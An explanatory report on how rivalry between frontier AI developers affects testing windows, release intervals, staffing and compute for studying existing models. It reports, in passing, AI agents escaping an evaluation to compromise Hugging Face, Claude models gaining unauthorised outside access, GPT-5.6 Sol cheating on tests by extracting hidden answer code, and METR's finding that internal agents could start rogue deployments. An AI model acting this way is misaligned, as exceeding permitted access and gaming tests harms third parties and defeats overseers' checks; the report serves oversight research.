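# How competition between frontier AI developers affects the time spent studying existing models

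## The race between AI developers and the two kinds of work

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far. At the end of 2026 they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all of them American. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot follow behind. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The leading group may be even smaller. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expects the other companies to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google still competes for the lead, however. In November, Anthropic had to pass a Google model to take first place in one widely cited ranking, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI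 Limits Cyber Model*.

These companies do two kinds of work on AI models. Studying a model means testing an existing model, explaining its behaviour, looking inside it, and investigating its failures. Building a model means working towards a more capable successor, which includes research on training methods, the training runs themselves, and the data and hardware for them. Both draw on the same researchers and computer chips, so time spent on one often reduces the time available for the other. A rival may release a better model at any time, and many people inside and outside the companies suspect that this pressure determines how the companies divide their effort and leaves less time for study.

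### One model from training to replacement

Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, in two stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), then shapes the model's skills and conduct. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood excerpts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike "personas" from the human writing in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects among them. If he is right, researchers cannot learn much about how a model will behave until post-training is well advanced, when the release date is close.

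Outsiders can't easily tell how long the finished Fable 5.2 existed before its public release, but they can estimate a maximum. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide for programmers, lists June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of the newest material in its training data. The finished model therefore existed for at most about five months before its release. The actual time was probably much shorter, because post-training takes up part of that period.

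Developers usually use a new model inside the company before releasing it. This internal deployment can serve both kinds of work, because employees learn how the model behaves while they use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. Models at this stage can be much more capable than any on sale. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had released days before.

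Testing for release happens in the same period. The company's own staff, and sometimes outside testers, examine late versions of the model, and the time available for this is called the testing window. The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Such tests can delay a release. According to Business Standard, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards after early evidence suggested that the model might reach the level of cyberattack skill the company defines as "critical". OpenAI later concluded that Astra had crossed that threshold, and released it.

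Developers can keep studying a model after they release it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, presumably because someone studied which requests the older safeguards wrongly blocked. The company also offers organisations it has verified the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2.

Finally, developers may replace their models quickly. The release interval, or the time between a developer's successive leading models, can be very short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. An old model remains available for a while after its successor appears. TecAdmin notes that Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, so researchers who only need to send it questions have at least a year to study it. Anthropic does not publish the model's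 internal workings, so research on those depends on whether its own staff still have time for it once a newer model is out.

Studying existing models also requires chips, because every test means running the model, often many thousands of times, on hardware that could be training or serving something else. Time on that hardware may be getting more expensive. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years, as AI systems themselves bid for it.

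### What study consists of

Capability tests show what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the law to require outside parties to run these tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a typical result from a controlled test, in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

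In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to provoke misuse by getting past a model's safeguards through trickery or persistence.

Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and also the research that aims to achieve this. An alignment assessment tests for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task or deceiving the user. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It could in principle show why a model behaved well in a test, which the behaviour alone cannot show.

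Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. The same month, according to Business Standard, Anthropic said that a review of its own evaluations had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Studying models can itself be dangerous if done carelessly. The OpenAI agents were running with fewer safeguards than the company's products have, because the test was meant to find the limit of their abilities.

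Monitoring after release, finally, watches real use for abuse and for faults that the tests missed.

A race may affect these kinds of work differently. Capability tests and red teaming have to be done by the release date, and a developer in a hurry can shorten them. Interpretability research has no such deadline, so a hurried developer would be more likely to neglect it gradually, by assigning good new researchers or new chips to training instead.

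### What a lead is worth and how long it lasts

The most obvious reward is money. *AI #190*, an issue of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that by late November Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and that each company was worth around $1.2 trillion. Anthropic had just completed its stock market listing, an offering of about $93.5 billion. According to *今週のAIニュース9選* (FORSMILE, 2026), a Japanese news digest, it also placed about $26 billion privately with seven companies, including its direct competitor Google.

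Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, each about eleven years of the company's revenue at the present rate. A company with commitments that large cannot easily let sales stall for a few months while its staff examine a finished model.

But these sums go to companies near the front, not only to the one in first place. In Parekh's comparison, the two companies' best models have identical scores, but their revenues are quite different. Customers also do not switch every time a new model sets a record. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5, an older one. The figures fit the view that falling out of the leading group would ruin a company, while a few weeks in second place would do it rather little harm. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much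 harm those weeks would do, and the argument about how competition affects the time spent studying existing models depends on it.

A lead also helps a company recruit and gain influence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He thinks a leading company has more influence over the others, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A critic of Anthropic, in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, interprets part of its strategy as staying at the frontier to keep "a seat at the table" when governments make policy.

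The evidence on how long leads last is better. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 changes at the top, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, at 98 days.

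The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, took the count as a sign of much fiercer competition and of smaller jumps from one leader to the next. The smaller jumps make the count weaker evidence of competition, because Epoch treats any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with 150.5 points against 150.0, a difference far inside the margin of error. By Epoch's dates, three of the six longest leads ended when OpenAI overtook its own model: o1-mini gave way to o1, o3-pro to GPT-5, and GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. So seven weeks is the usual time until some company, perhaps the same one, releases a model that scores at least slightly better. That is still a useful yardstick, because a developer that held back a record-setting model for seven more weeks of tests would give up about as much time as a typical leader spends in front.

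The race has not visibly slowed since June. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagships within ten days. Fable 5.2 set an Epoch record of 174 points. Eight days after its release, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5 points on a test of professional tasks, under conditions OpenAI chose. Each company cut the price of its top model by a fifth, to exactly the same level. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi press report, counts 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November. OpenAI released 14 of them, an average of one every 23 days, although many of the 44 are small or specialised versions.

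### The claim and the doubts about it

Rivalry between developers may move effort from studying models to building them. Developers compete for customers, capital and researchers, and one that slows down alone may lose ground to those that do not. Each may therefore study its models less than it would if it could count on the others to slow down too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this pattern a race to the bottom. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the extra time would go to alignment, interpretability, testing and more careful operations. Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside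 a developer.

Other insiders are blunter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, said companies were "underinvesting in safety". OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer. About 1,300 employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the US government for help.

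These people know the companies from the inside, and several spoke against their employers' commercial interest. But they mostly describe speed and danger. Only Benton's remark is directly about how much effort goes into safety, and the press account of it contains no figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but still believes the company "is trying its best". There is also some reason to be suspicious of the executives. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic and xAI were raising money for more capable systems while their leaders called for restraint.

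Even if the insiders are sincere, their claim could be wrong or less important than it sounds. One doubt is that good study may need newer models. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology with bacteria. On this view, building more capable models made useful study possible. Amodei now considers current models a "gold mine" of insight. He may well be right, but a sceptic can reply that next year's models will offer more, and that researchers should save their effort for those.

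Some study of existing models can also earn developers money. Amodei has argued that banks and operators of safety-critical systems hold back from using AI because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and that mortgage lenders can't legally use opaque models because the law requires an explanation for each decision. A developer that could explain its models would have new customers. If so, competition might increase the amount of study, at least of the kind that customers notice. Amodei's account of recruitment also supports this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced. He argues that a company that races on capability to lead on safety pushes its rivals to race on both, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate.

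The two kinds of work also overlap. A researcher who finds out why a model cheats, and changes post-training so that the next one does not, is both studying an existing model and helping to build a new one. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, makes the two kinds of work even harder to separate. OpenAI says that its models already speed up parts of the research on both building and aligning new models. Building could therefore accelerate without reducing the study of existing models, or it could advance much faster than that study.

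To judge whether competition shortens the study of existing models, researchers first need to measure how long developers and outside testers spend on a finished model, and how many people and chips they give to it. They then need an explanation of how a rival's progress could shorten that time, specific enough to be proved wrong. This explanation must be tested against other causes, since study might be short simply because the technology moves fast or because governments want speed. Researchers can then ask what additional weeks with an existing model would be worth, which determines how much a developer should give up to get them, alone or under a rule that also binds its rivals.

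## Measuring the time a model is studied

Measuring how long a model was studied requires a start date and an end date. Counting from the end of training includes any weeks in which nobody examined the finished model. Counting from the first internal use shows how long the company used the model before outsiders could. Counting from the day testers got access includes only the time in which they could test it.

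The period of study can be measured up to a model's release, the last point at which a bad test result can keep the model from the public. It can also be measured until the developer releases a successor. This longer period includes monitoring and research after release, and ends when the developer's staff have a newer model to attend to.

Even the end of training is hard to date, because developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, while training continues, and testers often receive one of these. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) considers starting a fixed test period at the first checkpoint, at the final one, or at any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the company deploys. The last option probably works best for measurement, because it counts work on a nearly finished version but excludes work on early versions that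 behaved quite differently. Somebody would have to judge the similarity, though. annawang also proposes that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor, which would at least date each version. Without such records, outsiders must piece the dates together from press reports and what developers and testers choose to disclose.

Four measures are useful. The developer's testing window runs from the first checkpoint that resembles the final model to the release. The outside testers' window runs from their first access to the release, although their report may be due earlier. The third measure is the interval between releases. The fourth is the time from a model's release to the publication of research on it, which shows how far published knowledge lags behind the models in use.

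### Reported testing windows

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, which is based on a Financial Times report. They found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. With the methods of the time, testers would have missed those capabilities if they'd had only a few weeks.

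The next well-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the first big model tested under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, people familiar with the matter said that staff had rushed the tests to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had sent launch party invitations before testing began. A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests were done in a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that the week was enough. The team had done dry runs beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming.

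Other testers had much longer with the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which describes the model's tests, reports that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to successive versions from early March to late June 2024, or from about ten weeks before the launch to about six weeks after it. GPT-4o was therefore tested for either one week or ten before launch, depending on which testers one counts. The one week probably matters more, because those tests were meant to show whether the model was too dangerous to release.

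In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with OpenAI's o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays that some had less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved described less thorough tests and insufficient resources. But METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, had three weeks with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*.

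The press comparison therefore compares the longest testing window for GPT-4 with the shortest for o3. Six months is about 26 weeks, so the window shrank by a factor of more than 26 for the o3 testers who had the least time, and by a factor of about nine if one uses METR's three weeks. Both reductions are large, but both are calculated from a single figure for GPT-4.

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models before release rose and then fell during 2025, rather than declining steadily. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February, then had three weeks with o3 in April, four with GPT-5 in August, and about two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November. This is the best series available, although it covers only one tester, and perhaps one that OpenAI treats better than most. It also leaves out models that METR may not have tested. METR's *How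 we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports, none of which covers GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. If METR had no access to some of these before release, its testing time for them was zero, and an average over the published reports would leave those zeros out.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were again complaining of getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, with a cap on how fast they could use it. Axios does not say how many testers complained or which developers they meant, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

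OpenAI's statements from the same summer suggest the opposite, but they contain few numbers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the public release on 9 July, says that the models went through the company's most extensive evaluation period yet, but does not give its length. When OpenAI introduced the family's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners in June, it said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses. Going by the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), that limited preview began on 26 June, 13 days before the public release. If "multiple" means at least two, OpenAI had at least about four weeks to study the model before releasing it publicly. METR (2026) published its own evaluation on the day the preview began, and does not state how long it had access.

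### Release intervals

Release dates are public, so the release interval is easier to measure. These are OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Public release | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
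| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The median of the six intervals is 56 days, close to the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. The intervals have not kept shrinking. The shortest was in early 2026, and OpenAI later took 75 days to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The median depends on which models are counted, so a figure for the release interval means little without its list of models. This series omits GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both from November 2025, and smaller versions such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Adding GPT-5.1-Codex-Max splits the first interval into 104 and 22 days, which leaves the median at 56. Dating GPT-5.6 Sol from its limited preview raises the median to 60. Leaving out GPT-5.3 Codex raises it to 77. The series arguably should leave that model out, since it already omits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,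 which is also a programming model. The Hindi press count of every OpenAI release in 2026, large or small, gave an average of one every 23 days.

The change since 2023 is large on any of these counts. Fourteen months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and another four before o1-preview in September 2024. Including GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 upgrade, splits the fourteen months into eight and six. The median of the three gaps is then six months, still more than twice the 77 days.

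The interval between releases measures how long a model remains the newest one its developer sells, and so how soon researchers have a reason to move on to another. Developers work on several models at once, so the 28 days between the releases of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 are not a direct measure of how long anyone tested GPT-5.4.

### How much study fits into a window

Two windows of the same length can contain very different amounts of study. METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how testing time can be lost. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and on 11 November told it to treat the second as final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November. All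 the results date from after the warning, except those labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. The fifteen days from first access to publication therefore contained at most one week of testing that fully counted, and only two days of that week came before the preliminary report.

METR still concluded that the model posed a low risk of the kinds it examined, partly because the model was a modest step beyond GPT-5, which METR had already tested. A minor version may need less time than a new generation, so testing windows in a series that mixes the two can get shorter even if nobody has become less careful. METR also relied on OpenAI's statements about how the model was trained and did not verify them independently. Testers probably depend more on such statements when the window is short.

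Much of the dispute over o3 was also about unfinished versions. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then continues to develop, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If OpenAI is right, almost all the time its testers spent on checkpoints counts as time spent studying the final models. But nobody can confirm that without comparing the two versions, which takes time with the final one. Fixes made during testing also make study time hard to measure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a release decision. Each fix changes the model slightly, so strictly speaking, only the time after the last fix is spent studying the version that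 goes on sale.

Automation lets developers do more testing in a day than they used to. When the Financial Times reported on o3, OpenAI pointed to automated tests, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports about 700,000 hours of automated red teaming, measured in running time on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Roughly 2,100 A100s running continuously could do that in two weeks, and about 350 could do it in twelve. Comparing only calendar time may therefore exaggerate how much study has shrunk since GPT-4. But red teaming is only one kind of study, and automating it cannot easily replace people who read what a model did and think of new questions.

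Limits on access, by contrast, reduce how much testing fits into a given period. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each attempt at a task, and checked 385 attempts at the longer tasks for cheating. Those attempts, one part of one evaluation, could have used about 12 billion tokens in total. A tester who shares a capped connection with others could run out of time in a period that would be long enough with full access.

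Testers may also use the whole window and still not get an answer. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. More days with the same tasks might not have helped much, because METR would first need tasks that are harder to cheat on.

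### Internal use before release

All these windows end at release, which makes sense if the danger is public misuse but less sense if the model could do harm inside the company, for example by getting around the limits its developer has set. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. A developer could test such a model for six weeks before release without having tested it before employees began to use it.

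In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It assumed that a similar model could already have been in internal use for 60 days. METR chose that figure before OpenAI had shared any information about internal use.

Measuring only the time before first internal use would leave out some study, because internal use can also be a form of study. OpenAI describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which it first deployed internally in a limited, monitored way. During that deployment, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing deployment evaluations had not captured. It is safest to report both the date internal use began and the release date, and to say how closely the company restricted use in between.

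Outside tests can come too early or too late in a model's development. A test of an unfinished version may miss what the last stage of training adds, and a test of the finished version may come after the company has been using the model for weeks. In 2025, critics objected that testers received unfinished versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that testers often received the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models itself, argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

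METR has also tried an approach that does not depend on releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The relevant measure for this approach is the share of the year that the assessments cover. The first covered four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR lists a second exercise from August to October. Between the two, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

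Embedded evaluators could close such gaps because they would have continuing access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If evaluators are fully embedded, the length of a testing window will matter less than the hours they work and what they are allowed to see.

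### Late research and withdrawn models

Academic research usually appears long after a model's release. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites an Oxford University study that found AI often gave wrong health advice. Its participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. When Axios discussed the study, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2, and GPT-4o was at least nineteen months old. Another study, on AI as a therapist, tested models as old as GPT-3. If a developer releases a new model every 56 days, a study that takes a year from first experiment to publication will appear when the model it tested is about six releases behind.

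Researchers with early access publish much sooner. METR's report on GPT-4o appeared in August 2024, about twelve weeks after the launch, while its reports on o3 and GPT-5 appeared on the day of release. By this measure, METR has become faster even as releases have sped up. This suggests much of the academic delay comes from late access, peer review and slow publication, which would exist without competition between developers. Faster releases increase the number of newer models on the market by the time a paper appears.

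A result from an older model may still hold for a newer one. In the Oxford study, the bad advice was mostly due to how people phrased their questions, and people may phrase them the same way to a newer model. Finding out would require repeating the experiment, ideally on the old and new models side by side.

When a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, outsiders can no longer check published results about it or compare it with its successor. The company can keep a copy and continue studying it. Withdrawal would not end outside study of Llama 3, because Meta released it for download and researchers can keep their own copies.

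If a team began studying Fable 5.2 on the day of its release and took a year to publish, Anthropic's guarantee to keep the model available would expire just as the team finished. Other researchers could not then count on having access to the model to check the result.

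## Counting the staff, computing power and papers

How much study a model gets depends on how many people and how much computing power a developer assigns to the work, as well as on the time available. Two people sharing a few chips will learn little about a finished model in a month. Developers publish few figures on this staff and computing power, and the published figures are rarely based on the same distinction between studying models and building them.

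### A rule for sorting the work

It is better to count time spent studying existing models by task than by team, because a safety team may spend its week on a new training method while a product team works out why a model invents its sources. A strict count includes a task only if it produces a finding about a model that already exists and the developer would still want that finding if it never trained another model. A generous count also includes tasks that meet only the first condition, and mixed work whose hours nobody can separate. Both counts exclude all other work, even if it improves safety.

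Post-training is the most common mixed case, because it often improves skill and conduct together. If a team trains a model to cheat less, the training counts as building, but finding out why the old version cheats and checking the new one count as study. The same person may do all three in one afternoon, though a developer that recorded hours by task could separate them. Without such records, the team belongs only in the generous count.

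Running a test can count as studying models at first and as building them later. Researchers who write a test for dangerous skills and run it on a finished model are studying that model. If the developer later trains models to score well on the test, or uses the score to choose between training methods, running it becomes part of building models. The test also becomes less informative, because a model may score well only because it has learned the test.

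Interpretability research can help the people who build the next model. For example, a team that explains how a model plans ahead may unintentionally give colleagues an idea for faster training. The team's work still counts as study, because nobody could have known about the later use at the time, and a count that depended on later uses would never be final. But a project to identify parts of a network that the next model could omit fails the second test, so only the generous count includes it.

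Under this rule, most security work doesn't count as study. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during a recent delay in training, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That may have made the company much safer, but fixing a server flaw reveals nothing about a model. Security staff do study a model when they test whether it can escape its restricted environment or review what its agents did inside the company. Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security and monitoring, but that includes both study and other security work, so outsiders can't tell how much study the move added.

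### A ledger of 100 staff

The following ledger is an illustration with invented numbers. It does not describe any real developer.

| Team | Staff | Study, strict count | Study, generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and products | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Evaluation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 30 |

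Between 15% and 30% of the staff study existing models, depending on whether the count is strict or generous. The whole difference comes from one team, and narrowing the range would require knowing how that team spends its time. Reporting the range keeps readers from mistaking a difference in counting method for a difference in effort, as they would if one developer published only the higher figure and its rival only the lower.

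Reporting the range can also show a change that a single figure would hide. If the developer moved five evaluators to post-training, the generous count would stay at 30% but the strict count would fall to 10%.

The share also depends on who is counted in the total. Suppose 30 of the 60 people in the first row work only on products. Leaving out those 30 and the infrastructure staff reduces the total to 60 people, and the same 15 to 30 people make up 25% to 50% of it. Either total is valid, but a share means little unless the developer says who is included in the total.

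### Computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

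Leike's statement supports Fortune's anonymous sources, and it is fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI broke the promise. But without a published figure for what the team used, outsiders cannot tell whether it got 2% or 10%.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would buy later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A team whose allocation stayed fixed at 20% of the 2025 budget would have had less than 7% of the 2026 budget. Much of the team's work was also about how to supervise future models, including with automated alignment research, rather than about studying existing ones.

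Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is probably the most detailed public estimate of how a frontier developer divides its computing. It starts from figures that OpenAI showed investors that September and journalists later reported: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

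It then estimated what the final training runs cost for the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied estimates of the number of Nvidia H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000), the running time (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million. It put the cost of all the final runs at about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total.

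The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI's estimate has no separate category for studying existing models. Safety tests and interpretability research must have drawn on that $4.5 billion or on the money for running models, but they could have used a tenth of it or a hundredth.

The pattern seems to hold beyond OpenAI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, with wide margins of error. Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring more data. Anthropic has since listed,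 but even an audited total for research and development would not separate studying existing models from building new ones.

They also point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final training run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments. If the same is true of tests and interpretability experiments, studying existing models would account for a larger share of spending than of the calculations performed.

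### Published research

Papers are easier to count because they are public. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. That averages less than one paper per company per month, though a single paper can contain a year's work by a large team.

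The institute also asked which approaches companies have a reason to pursue even if they publish nothing about them. It identified three that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain a stronger incentive to pursue. These were safety among many interacting AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and the study of "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a fault such as deceptiveness so that researchers can examine it. This is some evidence that commercial incentives affect which questions companies study, but it does not show that rivalry reduces the total amount of research.

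Strauss and colleagues took a larger sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, 1,178 (about 12%) were about safety or reliability. Both counts include the universities' papers, so the percentage is not the companies' own share. The researchers found that company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in areas such as health care, finance, false information and addictive features.

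Under the sorting rule, the companies could be studying existing models even less than the 12% suggests. A paper on a new way to align models during training, for example, counts as safety research but is about how to train models. Research on deployed systems nearly always counts as both safety research and the study of existing models, and the companies were neglecting it. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because only the companies have records of how people use their products.

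Secrecy can also distort counts of papers. Suppose a developer publishes 20 papers a year on safety and 80 on building models, then starts keeping 60 of the 80 secret from its rivals. Safety's share of its published papers rises from 20% to 50%, even though its researchers are doing the same work. Competition could therefore make a developer look more careful. Developers also have good reasons to keep some safety work secret, such as the details of safeguards that an attacker could use, and this lowers safety's share.

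### Staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives the most relevant recent staffing figure. Documented workweeks on safety and alignment grew 77% from January to September, through new hires and researchers who moved from other work. No other major research area at the company grew by as many workweeks. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July.

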